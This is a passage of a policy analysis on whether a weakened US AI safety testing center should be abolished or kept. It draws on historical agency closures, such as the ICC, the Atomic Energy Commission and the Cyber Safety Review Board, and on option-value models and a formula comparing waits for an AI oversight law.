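In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of 175 federal agencies that existed in 1923 were still open 50 years later. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), Lewis objected that Kaufman's method missed every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. It also covered only cabinet departments, where agencies may be safer. Lewis instead listed 426 agencies that the government created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had closed by the end of that period. Lewis gives the share as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, which is the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the research.

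The agencies Lewis studied had about a 4% chance of closing in an average year, while Kaufman's results imply a yearly risk of about 0.3%. Old agencies in cabinet departments seem to be very durable, unlike newer ones.

Politics explains much of the difference in closure risk between agencies. Lewis estimates that the risk rises by about 67% when the president is from a different party than the president who was in office when the agency was created, and roughly doubles when one party holds both the White House and Congress. Agencies that Congress created by statute face about half the risk of those the executive created. The American AI Safety Institute had all three disadvantages in 2025. The first two alone would make closure more than three times as likely as under a president from the original party and a divided government.

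The US center is still in danger of being abolished. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found that the risk of closure peaks about five years after an agency's creation. The center will turn five in November 2028, the month of the next presidential election. But these estimates apply to it only loosely, because Lewis left out advisory bodies, research institutions and offices too small for the government's official manual.

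"Termination" also covers different kinds of events. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if the government closed it along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, they eliminated the Bureau of Mines, its staff and most of its work. They also ended the National Biological Service, but most of its people and tasks moved to the US Geological Survey. Both count as terminated. Commerce Secretary Lutnick changed the AI institute's name and functions but left it at NIST, so it would count as surviving. If he had also moved it to the Energy Department, Lewis could have counted it as terminated even if the same people were still doing the same tests.

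Lewis notes that the functions of a terminated agency usually go to another one. These functions tend to survive because Congress has written them into law and rarely repeals them. No law requires the government to test frontier models, so the center's tests might not continue if it closed. The board that investigated cyber-attacks had no statute either, and its work stopped.

### Huntington's case against the railway regulator

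The best argument for closing a body that has lost its purpose is about railways. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which Congress created in 1887, set limits on what railways could charge. Huntington (1952), in *The Marasmus of the ICC*, argued that the commission was wasting away because it had come to depend on the companies it regulated. ("Marasmus" is a medical word for a gradual wasting of the body.)

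Huntington thought every agency needs more political support than opposition, or it will lose its money and powers. Farmers and merchants who suffered from high freight rates were the commission's first supporters. With President Theodore Roosevelt's help, they won it much stronger powers in 1906, which it used to end the worst abuses. This success weakened its support, because the satisfied farmers and merchants lost interest. The railways, meanwhile, had decided to accept regulation. After the First World War the commission turned to them for support, and they defended it against attempts to put it under the president's control.

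That support became a weakness when trucks, barges and aircraft began to take the railways' business. Huntington wrote that the commission let railways cut their rates where they competed with ships and raise them elsewhere. The coastal shipping fleet shrank from 235 vessels in 1939 to 78 in 1949, although the war was partly responsible. The commission also sided with the railways when the Justice Department tried to recover several hundred million dollars in wartime overcharges. The Supreme Court upheld the commission in about 93% of cases in the late 1930s, but in only 74% between 1946 and 1950.

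Huntington favoured abolition because independence is meant to keep a regulator impartial, and once the regulator depends on a single industry, independence only protects its bias. He objected to an agency "masquerading as an impartial tribunal" while it controlled the railways' competitors. This resembles the worry about lent credibility, since the commission's reputation for fairness made its favours to the railways harder to challenge.

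But Huntington wanted to replace the ICC, not end the regulation of transport. He proposed giving the commission's executive tasks to the Secretary of Commerce and dividing the rest among three new commissions for rail, road and water, which would sit in the Commerce Department and follow the secretary's general policy. His proposal therefore doesn't support closing a body and hoping that something better follows.

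C. Dickerman Williams, a former chief lawyer of the Commerce Department, answered Huntington in *The ICC Re-Examined* (1953), a printed debate. Williams expected the department to become as sympathetic to the railways as the commission was, because it already promoted shipping and aviation and was close to business. The Commerce Secretary had reportedly just backed a bill to speed up railway rate increases, though the supposedly captured commission opposed it. Williams also warned that policy would change sharply with each new secretary. Huntington replied that precedent and reliance on civil servants would limit such swings. He also wanted to stop the secretary from firing commissioners or deciding individual cases.

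Charles Morgan, a researcher at the commission, disputed Huntington's evidence. He argued that an outsider cannot tell whether a decision favours the railways without asking why the commission made it, since refusing a rate increase that a railway needs to run a decent service would not help its customers. Huntington answered that he was describing who gained from the commission's decisions, not whether those decisions were wise. That answer weakens his case for abolition, because if most of the decisions were right on their merits, the pattern of who gained is alone a poor reason to abolish the commission.

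The US center is already inside the Commerce Department and under its secretary, where Huntington wanted to put the ICC's successors. Its experience there supports Williams's warning more than Huntington's reply, because Lutnick rewrote the center's mandate within months of taking office. The center's directors have none of the protections Huntington wanted for commissioners, which would have helped Collin Burns. Huntington's diagnosis also only partly fits the center, which depends on AI companies for access to their models, much as the ICC depended on the railways for political support, but the center's worst losses in 2026 came from the White House.

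The ICC closed in 1995, 43 years after Huntington's article. By then, Congress had removed much of its work, mainly through laws in 1976 and 1980 that let railways and trucking companies set more of their own prices. The remaining duties went to a new Surface Transportation Board in the Transportation Department, and the ICC's last chair, Linda Morgan, became the board's first chair. Most of the change in policy therefore happened before the ICC closed.

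### Two agencies broken up

The Atomic Energy Commission had a conflict of purpose much like the US center's. A 1954 law required it both to promote civilian nuclear power and to regulate its safety. By the early 1970s, critics accused it of playing down its own engineers' doubts about reactors' emergency cooling systems. In 1974 Congress abolished it, giving research and promotion to an agency that soon became part of the Energy Department, and safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

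The NRC took over the old commission's regulatory staff, so there was no gap in inspection or licensing. Its first chairman, William Anders, had been a member of the old commission. But the split changed some decisions. The old commission had begun a reassuring study of reactor accidents, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary. That March it ordered five reactors to shut down because of errors in calculating how their pipes would withstand an earthquake.

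Two weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A stuck valve had caused similar trouble at an Ohio plant in 1977, but the NRC had not made sure that other operators learned from it. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC, and recommended replacing its five commissioners with a single administrator. President Carter kept the commissioners but gave their chairman more power. The NRC tightened its rules on training and emergency planning.

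Separating the two jobs removed an obvious conflict and probably made the regulator somewhat bolder, but it did not quickly change how the staff thought. The largest reforms came after an accident, inside a body the government chose to keep. Congress could do the same with the US center by moving its duty to resist foreign regulation to another office and leaving the testers where they are. That would address the worst part of the conversion without abolishing the center.

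Like the center, the Minerals Management Service was created by a cabinet secretary's order. This Interior Department agency, set up in 1982, leased areas of seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that staff in the agency's Denver office had accepted gifts from oil companies, and that some had used drugs and had sex with company employees. The agency's reputation was already poor when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers and starting an enormous oil spill.

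A month after the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the Minerals Management Service split into three. One part would collect revenue, another would manage leasing, and a third, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, would inspect the rigs. The split took until October 2011, and most of the staff moved to the new offices.

Regulation did become stricter. In October 2010 the department required independent engineers to certify parts of well designs and made companies adopt safety management programs. But those rules came a year before the safety bureau opened, so they were more a result of the spill than of the reorganisation. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office found that the bureau had made limited progress on long-standing weaknesses in how it investigated incidents and enforced environmental rules, and that it was still using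 some procedures from before the spill.

British evidence also suggests that replacing an agency does not reliably improve performance. *The Politics of Agency Death* covers British executive agencies, which carry out tasks for ministers, from 1989 to 2012. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to be closed than the others. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Targets are a crude measure, and a new agency may have a harder job than the old one. Still, these findings give little reason to expect that a disappointing AI testing body's successor would be better just because it is new.

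Both American replacements also had power over companies from their first day, because federal law already required nuclear plants to have licences and let the Interior Department control offshore drilling. A testing office that replaced the US center would have to ask AI companies for their cooperation again, unless Congress passed one of the bills now before it.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

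The Cyber Safety Review Board was a group of officials and outside experts that investigated major hacking incidents. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021. At a U.S. Senate hearing, Senator Gary Peters compared it to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The Department of Homeland Security housed the board and in 2023 asked Congress to put it into law with a draft bill called *To establish the Cyber Safety Review Board, and for other purposes*, but Congress did not pass it.

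The Cyber Safety Review Board had no regulatory power, but it could still embarrass a large company. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into American officials' email, and it blamed the company's weak security culture. Microsoft accepted responsibility and promised changes.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's next inquiry was into Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers linked to China who had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies. The Trump administration removed all the board's members in January 2025, while the board was developing its report, according to Communications Daily's *Trump Administration Fires Board Working on Salt Typhoon Investigation* (2025). SC Media's *Trump's disbanding of Cyber Safety Review Board draws ire* reports that the Department of Homeland Security ended all memberships on its advisory committees at once,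 and that the acting secretary said members could reapply.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's inquiry into the Salt Typhoon hacking campaign stopped, and no sign has emerged that anyone finished it. In April 2025 Jamil Jaffer, a former board member, complained that no government body was examining the campaign adequately (Livesay, 2025, *Former CSRB member calls for revival of investigation into Salt Typhoon campaign*). Four Democratic senators later asked Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem to restore the board, arguing that the public was losing a full account of the intrusion's origin and scale (The Record, 2025, *Senators call on Trump admin to reinstate cyber review board*). Noem admitted to Congress that the administration did not necessarily know how to stop the next such attack, according to Just Security.

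Other agencies did part of the board's work. In August 2025 the National Security Agency, the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and foreign partners published detailed technical advice that helped network defenders understand how the hackers operated and find them. But the board would also have asked why the companies were so easy to break into and what the government had missed, and agencies that share responsibility for those failures are badly placed to answer. CyberScoop's *FBI confirms Salt Typhoon still ongoing* (2026) suggests that the hacking had not stopped.

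On 18 November 2026, almost 22 months after the dismissals, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a proposal for a successor that would also cover AI. The immediate prompt was a series of technology outages. If Congress passes the bill, the new board may be better than the old one because it would have a legal basis and a wider remit. But the country would have gone about two years or more without a board, and the new one would have to investigate Salt Typhoon long after witnesses had changed jobs and companies had replaced the affected equipment.

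The board's case is the best available guide to what would follow if the US center closed. Both bodies depended on executive decisions and companies' cooperation, and both dealt with fast-moving technical risks. Both began under Biden and lost favour under Trump. The comparison may understate how hard it would be to rebuild the center, because the board's members had other jobs and could be called back fairly easily. The center's full-time testers would have to find new work, and a successor would then have to hire them away.

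It might also be too pessimistic about how soon officials would notice the loss of useful tests. No one in the White House needed the Salt Typhoon report to make a decision, whereas officials have been deciding for months which frontier models companies may release. If they were using the tests, they would notice the loss sooner.

### Is closure easier to fight than quiet weakening?

The board's supporters at least knew what they had lost. Freeman and Jacobs (2021) argue in *Structural Deregulation* that presidents can disable an agency without openly changing its duties, by leaving posts empty, ignoring its experts, moving its money elsewhere, overloading it with pointless tasks or damaging its reputation. Each step looks like ordinary management, and the total effect becomes clear only later. Courts can do little to help, because the main law on agency decisions largely exempts internal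 management and personnel. The US center's experience in 2026 fits this description well.

Freeman and Jacobs contrast quiet weakening with the open repeal of an agency's rules. A repeal usually has to follow public procedures, opponents can challenge it in court, and the next administration can reverse it fairly easily. They don't compare quiet weakening with closing an agency, but a supporter of abolition could borrow part of their argument and say that closure is visible, so it should produce the protest that a slow decline does not.

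However, closure lacks the other two advantages of open repeal. A court can stop an illegal closure only if a law protects the body, as when a judge blocked the closure of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. And a new administration can reissue an old rule much more easily than it can reassemble a staff. Carpenter and Lewis argue that politicians hesitate to end agencies largely because the decision is irreversible.

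The publicity that follows an abolition has achieved little. The dismissal of the cyber board made headlines within days and drew complaints from senators, but the Trump administration did not restore it. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment publicly, and its supporters spent more than 20 years failing to reopen it. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) had a basis in statute, thousands of employees and many lawsuits in its defense, but the administration cancelled most of its programs and moved the rest into the State Department by July 2025. In *President Trump’s Campaign of ‘Structural Deregulation’*, written in the first weeks of that administration, Freeman and Jacobs admitted that their earlier warnings had not been pessimistic enough.

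An agency's work can be weakened quietly for years, as gun research at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was, but employees sometimes reveal what is happening. Employees of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did so in the early 1980s, when they spoke to congressional investigators. Closing an agency sends these potential witnesses away.

The US center's case is closer to EPA's. Its troubles reached the newspapers and Congress within weeks, and in July it published an assessment of a Chinese model. Whatever the reason, supporters of the weakened center got more within two months than supporters of the closed cyber board got in nearly two years. Premise 5 in the argument for abolition therefore has some support for its claim that closure would expose the gap, but very little for its claim that closure would let pressure build.

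Publicity can also help the people who want to close an agency. In the British study, heavy media attention made ministers more likely to end agencies their predecessors had created, since this was a way to distinguish themselves. An administration that closed the AI center might present the closure as proof that it was cutting regulation, and would then find it harder to reverse the decision.

### Who could fill the gap?

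Several organisations already do work like the center's, so closing it would not end all outside scrutiny of American models, but none of them would cover everything the center does.

| Possible substitute | Tests frontier models itself | Can compel developers | Main weakness as a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Yes, including American ones | No | Answers to another government |
| US security agencies | Yes, mainly for hacking ability | Not to submit models | Little interest in risks outside security |
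| American states | Not as a routine | Yes, to publish plans and report incidents | Few technical staff |
| Private evaluators | Yes | No | Depend on companies for access and often for money |

UK AISI is the strongest of them, because it already tests American models and publishes some of the results. But British officials are not in the meetings where Washington decides whether to restrict a model, and they learn American secrets only when American agencies choose to share them. Companies also cooperate with Britain voluntarily, and most would probably defer to the White House if it objected to a foreign government examining unreleased American technology. The US center makes this cooperation somewhat easier to defend politically, because Britain is then working with an American partner, as it did on Kimi K3.

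States can compel developers, which neither institute can do. The version of New York's law that the governor agreed to in December 2025 creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, found that states were continuing to make their own rules while Congress debated. But under these laws officials mostly learn what a company has found in its own models, and they would need testers to check those findings. A state could hire some or pay a private firm, but it would have to compete with AI companies for the same few people while offering state salaries. It would also have no access to classified knowledge about weapons, and Congress could still override its law.

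Private evaluators will probably grow whatever happens to the center, because the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside auditors. These evaluators can pay better than the government and start work sooner, and nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research have already tested unreleased models. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one, much as AIG ended up with a weak supervisor. Somebody has to decide which auditors are competent and drop the rest. The draft Great American AI Act would have had the center certify them, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Closing the center would remove an obvious candidate for checking the auditors just as the government begins to rely on them.

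A combination of substitutes might work better than any one of them. California could require a developer to disclose its tests, a nonprofit could repeat them, and UK AISI could examine the model before release. For a widely used commercial model, this might bring more public scrutiny than the US center now provides, because the center publishes almost nothing about American models. The arrangement would be weakest if a company and the White House both wanted to keep a dangerous, unreleased model secret. Federal officials would need advice from people who had tested the model, understood more than its hacking ability and did not work for its maker. The center employs such people, although in 2026 decision-makers seldom consulted them.

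## How can the gains from keeping the body be weighed against the costs?

A weakened testing body costs some money every year and may make Congress less eager to pass a strong law, but it may also help such a law take effect sooner. The two effects on the law can be compared by measuring each in months of waiting for effective oversight.

### The idle factory

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open in case it is wanted later. In 1994 the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck modelled a firm deciding whether to run, idle or scrap a factory that is losing money. An idle factory needs upkeep, but restarting it costs much less than building a new one. The firm should therefore pay for the upkeep as long as it costs less than the expected saving, and scrap the factory once the upkeep exceeds that saving.

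Martin and Brandão applied this model to drillships in *Oversupply of Offshore Drilling Rigs and Optimal Strategy*. The daily hire of a large drillship fell from about $620,000 at the end of 2012 to $200,000 at the end of 2016, and two years later almost half the world's fleet was idle. Maintaining an idle ship cost about $5.5 million a year. Reactivating it cost $60 million, compared with $346.5 million for a new one, and a scrapyard would pay about $31 million for it. They concluded that owners should neither reactivate nor scrap their idle ships.

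A rough calculation with their figures shows why. An owner who keeps the ship and later needs it saves $286.5 million on a new one but gives up the scrap money, for a net gain of about $256 million. Keeping the ship costs about $7 million a year, counting upkeep and the lost interest on the scrap money at 5%. If the owner would otherwise buy a new ship when the market recovered, keeping the old one pays as long as the yearly chance of recovery is above about 3%.

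On money alone, keeping the US center is even easier to justify, because $10 million a year is trivial beside the harm a dangerous model could do. But a weak testing body might make a strong law less likely, whereas an idle drillship does not make its owner less likely to need one. The factory model leaves out this kind of cost, so it needs an extra term for it.

The model also assumes that upkeep preserves the asset. *Perishable Investment and Hysteresis in Capital Formation* describes assets, such as advertising and dealer networks, that quickly become worthless if a firm stops using them. Skill at testing AI models is probably similar, because the models change fast. A body with a name and a budget line but no testers would save very little time. The center's staff still test models, so it is more like a factory running at low output than an idle one.

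Another reason for caution about closing such a body is that it may be hard to recreate. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) showed that a firm needs better conditions to enter a market than to stay in it, even when entry costs are small. Governments may behave the same way, so a threat serious enough to keep an existing office open might not be enough to make anyone create a new one.

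Real owners do not follow such models exactly. Moel and Tufano found that this kind of model was good at predicting when companies opened and shut mines, but that the decision to shut a mine also depended on how profitable the company's other mines and businesses were. Governments also close bodies for reasons that have little to do with what those bodies are worth. The cyber board lost its members when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed everyone on its advisory committees at once.

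### A formula for the wait

A strong oversight law here means one that lets the government stop the release of a dangerous model. Let *p* be the yearly chance that Congress passes such a law if the government closes the body, and *p'* the yearly chance if the government keeps it. If *p* stays constant, the average wait for the law is 12/*p* months.

Let *S* be the number of months that an existing body saves in putting the law into effect, and *q* the chance that the law uses that body. The expected saving is then *q* × *S*. On average, keeping the body brings effective oversight sooner when

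12/*p'* − 12/*p* < *q* × *S*

The left side is the extra wait for a law, and the right side is the time saved after it passes.

Suppose *p* is 0.30, *S* is 9 and *q* is 0.5. The average wait for a law after closure is then 40 months, and the expected saving from keeping the body is 4.5 months. If the body has no effect on Congress, keeping it is clearly better. But if it lowers the yearly chance of a law from 0.30 to 0.27, the average wait grows to 44.4 months, and the extra wait cancels all but about two days of the saving.

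These numbers are illustrative and uncertain. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the Senate had no timetable for voting on any of three AI proposals. The three December bills and the coming Democratic majorities have since made a law more likely, though President Trump could still veto a bill. A 10% to 60% chance of a law passing each year seems defensible.

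*S* is probably smaller than the six to 18 months it might take to rebuild a testing office, because a new office could hire people while officials wrote the rules. The 18-month delay in the SAFE AI draft might be long enough to get a new office ready. But the draft's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, and the commerce secretary would need advice from people who already knew which models were dangerous. For that power, an existing body would save nearly all the rebuilding time.

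As for *q*, only one of the three December bills names the center, although a new regulator could still hire the center's staff. Politicians could instead assign oversight to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

With *S* at nine months, the table shows how much keeping the body can reduce *p*, the chance of a law, before closing the body becomes better. The reductions are relative, so a 10% reduction lowers a *p* of 0.30 to 0.27.

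| Yearly chance of a law if the body closes | Average wait | Tolerable fall, *q* = 1 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 120 months | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| 30% | 40 months | 18% | 10% | 4% |
| 60% | 20 months | 31% | 18% | 8% |

By this formula, people who doubt that Congress will pass a law have a weaker case for keeping the body, though they might be expected to hold on to whatever oversight exists. When a law is already unlikely, a small further fall in its chances adds many months to the wait, while the body still saves the same few months at the end.

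Nobody can measure a fall from 0.30 to 0.27, even with the experiments on voluntary environmental programs as a guide. The closest recent test involved a weak bill, which should satisfy legislators more than a weak office would. In October, Hashim warned in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that a draft Anthropic was circulating could "slam" the policy window shut. Less than seven weeks later, members of Congress had proposed the strongest AI bills so far. The draft may not have had time to do damage, but it evidently did not affect legislators much.

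The body could also make a law more likely. If its published findings raised the yearly chance of a law to 0.33, the average wait would fall to about 36 months, and keeping the body would bring oversight about eight months sooner. The formula's result therefore depends heavily on whether the staff can publish.

### What the formula leaves out

The body may provide some protection while Congress decides. If its tests now give 5% of the protection that a strong law would, beyond what other testers would provide without it, then over a wait of about 44 months they give as much protection as about two months of that law. With *p* at 0.30 and *q* at 0.5, counting this protection raises the tolerable fall in the chance of a law from 10% to nearly 15%.

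The share is probably higher for UK AISI, so the case for closing it would need much stronger evidence. The share could also be negative for a body that makes officials or buyers careless. If it were minus 5%, the tolerable fall would drop to less than 6%.

Average waits also don't account for when harm occurs. A law that passes in 2030 cannot prevent a catastrophe next year. Suppose a new body would need 18 months to put a law into effect and the existing one would need nine. The table gives the chance that oversight is working by various dates, treating the yearly chances as steady rates.

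| Time from now | Body closed, *p* = 0.30 | Body kept, *p'* = 0.27 and *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 14% | 21% |
| 3 years | 36% | 39% |
| 5 years | 65% | 65% |
| 8 years | 86% | 84% |

The average wait for oversight is almost the same under both policies, but keeping the body gives a better chance of oversight in the next few years. Keeping it saves time, which matters most if a law passes soon, but it also makes a law less likely, and most of the harm from that comes later. Someone who expects dangerous AI within three years should therefore be more willing to keep a weak body than someone who expects it in ten.

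The chance of a law passing is also unlikely to stay constant. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI described lawmaking to Transformer as "punctuated equilibria", long lulls broken by short bursts of legislation. An accident could start a burst. An existing body would be most useful then, because saving nine months matters more after a serious accident than during a lull.

Closing the body might prompt Congress to pass a law. If Congress has a 30% chance of acting each year with the body open, closure would have to raise that to about 34% to make up for the lost 4.5 months. Closing the cyber board had no such effect for nearly two years. The effect would also depend on who closed the body and why. An administration that closed it to reduce regulation would be unlikely to sign a strong law soon afterwards. If Congress closed it in the same law that created a better agency, Congress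 would already have acted.

Finally, some oversight laws would work much better than others. Even a new agency only 5% more effective than a restored center would make up for a six-month delay within ten years. That advantage is a reason to replace the body once the new agency is ready, but not to close it beforehand. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over its predecessor's regulatory staff when it opened, so the government was never without inspectors.

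Waiting for news also has some value. *Hysteresis due to irreversible exit* (Guerra, Kort and colleagues, 2018) studies a firm that can either idle a business or abandon it forever. When prices are just above the level at which the firm would abandon the business, it may do best to keep operating for the moment, then abandon the business if prices fall and, surprisingly, idle it if they rise. A government unsure about its testing body can similarly wait to see what the next Congress does, since it can close the body later but cannot easily reverse a closure.

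### When closing comes out ahead

Closing the body is better when keeping it would save little time. If most of the testers have gone, *S* might be two months, and if legislators also distrust the body, *q* might be 0.2. The expected saving is then less than half a month, and a 1% fall in the chance of a law would cancel it. Such an office would probably also do little useful testing, so almost any false reassurance would justify closing it.

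Closing a body can also be worthwhile while its staff are still good, if other institutions must accept its findings. The European Commission's data decision still relied on the American privacy board after Trump had left it with too few members to make formal decisions. If Congress let companies escape liability because the center had tested their models, and officials could dictate the results, the tests would do more harm than good. The legal protection would have to end with the center, or companies might keep it without being tested.

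Keeping the body is better than abolishing it when its staff can still find dangerous flaws, somebody with power hears about those flaws, and a future law is likely to need the staff. The center has always met the first condition but has met the second only sometimes.

### Terms that change the result

Congress or a commerce secretary could improve the bargain by changing the terms on which the center operates.

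| Term | Main effect | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish | Raises *p'* by giving legislators evidence | Companies may share less, which lowers *S* |
| Stated limits on what tests cover | Raises *p'* by reducing unearned trust | Busy readers may ignore them |
| Protected tenure for the director | Preserves *S* and raises *q* | Courts may not enforce it |
| Outside audit | Raises *p'* and *q* by exposing decline early | Uses up time in a small office |
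| Expiry date | Raises *p'* by forcing another vote | Lowers *S* and *q* if staff leave early |
| No displacement of state law | Raises *p'* by denying companies a trade | Costs the bill some supporters |

Publishing the center's findings would probably help the most, because it affects both sides of the formula. Legislators could use the findings to argue for a law and to judge whether the center was good enough to build on. The June draft of the Great American AI Act offers a model for protecting sensitive details. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, companies publishing risk reports could black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The same exceptions could apply to the center's reports.

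According to the Cato Institute, the draft would also have required the center to brief Congress on companies' incident reports and identify gaps in its legal authority. A duty to report those gaps would cost almost nothing. If the center told Congress every year which dangers it had not tested and which companies had refused it access, politicians would find it harder to pretend that the center had AI under control.

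Protecting the director is harder. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) says that the commerce secretary would appoint the center's director. Congress could set a fixed term and limit the reasons for dismissal, but those limits might not survive in court now that the Supreme Court has upheld Trump's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. Congress could instead require written reasons before a dismissal took effect, which would be weaker but easier to defend, and would at least have made it more embarrassing to remove Collin Burns after four days.

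Outside audits could cover the companies, the center or both. Under the June draft, private auditors would have examined developers twice a year and whenever the center's director asked, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The auditors could refer violations to federal and state attorneys general, and would have to if a catastrophe was imminent. A serious warning could therefore reach someone with legal power even if the White House silenced the center. The Government Accountability Office could audit the center itself, checking each year what the staff had tested and which findings officials had held back.

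Khan notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government might assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private auditors could. If Congress agreed, it would need the center's testers more, which would raise both *q* and *S*.

An expiry date works best on the concessions to industry. The June draft's three-year limit also covered the developers' duties to publish reports and hire auditors. It would have forced Congress to reconsider the law, but good staff might have left in the third year and companies might have waited for the law to lapse. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* criticized the July version of the FRONTIER Act for not tying its preemption of state laws to the new federal duties. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, states would still be unable to replace them. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that voids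 either the preemption or the duties if a court strikes down the other.

State laws matter more now than they did when OpenAI first proposed displacing them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has joined California and New York in enacting a frontier AI law. These laws provide some oversight while there is no federal law, and they give Congress a model. A bill that preserves them might lose some Republican votes, but Representative Celeste Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's Republican sponsor, treats preserving them as an advantage. In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Maloy said the bill leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

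### When the terms are bad

Staff at a converted body can affect how much false reassurance it gives, even though they cannot rewrite its mandate. They can put their findings in writing, state what each test did not cover, and object when a superior describes a limited test as proof of safety. Federal law protects employees who warn Congress or an inspector general of a substantial danger to public safety. It does not let them publish classified material, and a separate law forbids them from revealing companies' trade secrets.

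If none of that works, a tester can resign and explain why, though the center usually loses skill as a result. Suppose several resignations reduced *S* from nine months to six. With *q* at 0.5, the expected saving would fall by 1.5 months. The publicity would make up for this if it raised the yearly chance of a law from 27% to about 28%, which a well-documented resignation by a respected scientist could plausibly do. A quiet resignation would lose the same skill without the publicity. It also wouldn't help for everyone to resign at once, because although the headlines might be better, nobody would be left to do the testing under a new law.

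Testers inside the companies may know things that government staff do not, such as whether a company withheld its strongest model from a test. The June draft would have protected employees and contractors who reported violations. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* considered this the draft's best provision because it covered the whole industry, did not expire and did not let workers sign their rights away. The sponsors left it out of the July bill. Restoring it would give Congress another source of information if the center stopped reporting.

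Outside experts have more freedom to set conditions. A well-known scientist who joins as an adviser improves the center's work but also lends it credibility, so the scientist should ask for permission to publish before accepting. An expert can work on one project without endorsing the center's other work, much as Scale AI did when it released its chemistry benchmark under its own name. If officials misuse the work, the expert can withdraw and publish an account of what the center did and did not examine, as far as any confidentiality agreement allows.

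OpenAI and Anthropic have already described flaws that the center found in their products. A simpler step would be for either company to state in every release document how long the center had access to the model, which dangers it tested and what remained unfixed. A company could also agree in advance to let the center publish its findings, which would leave the White House as the only obstacle to publication.

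Withdrawing from testing is a much less convincing protest when a company does it, because the company also escapes scrutiny. A company that believes the center is no longer independent can show it is sincere by giving UK AISI or a nonprofit evaluator the same access and letting them publish the results.
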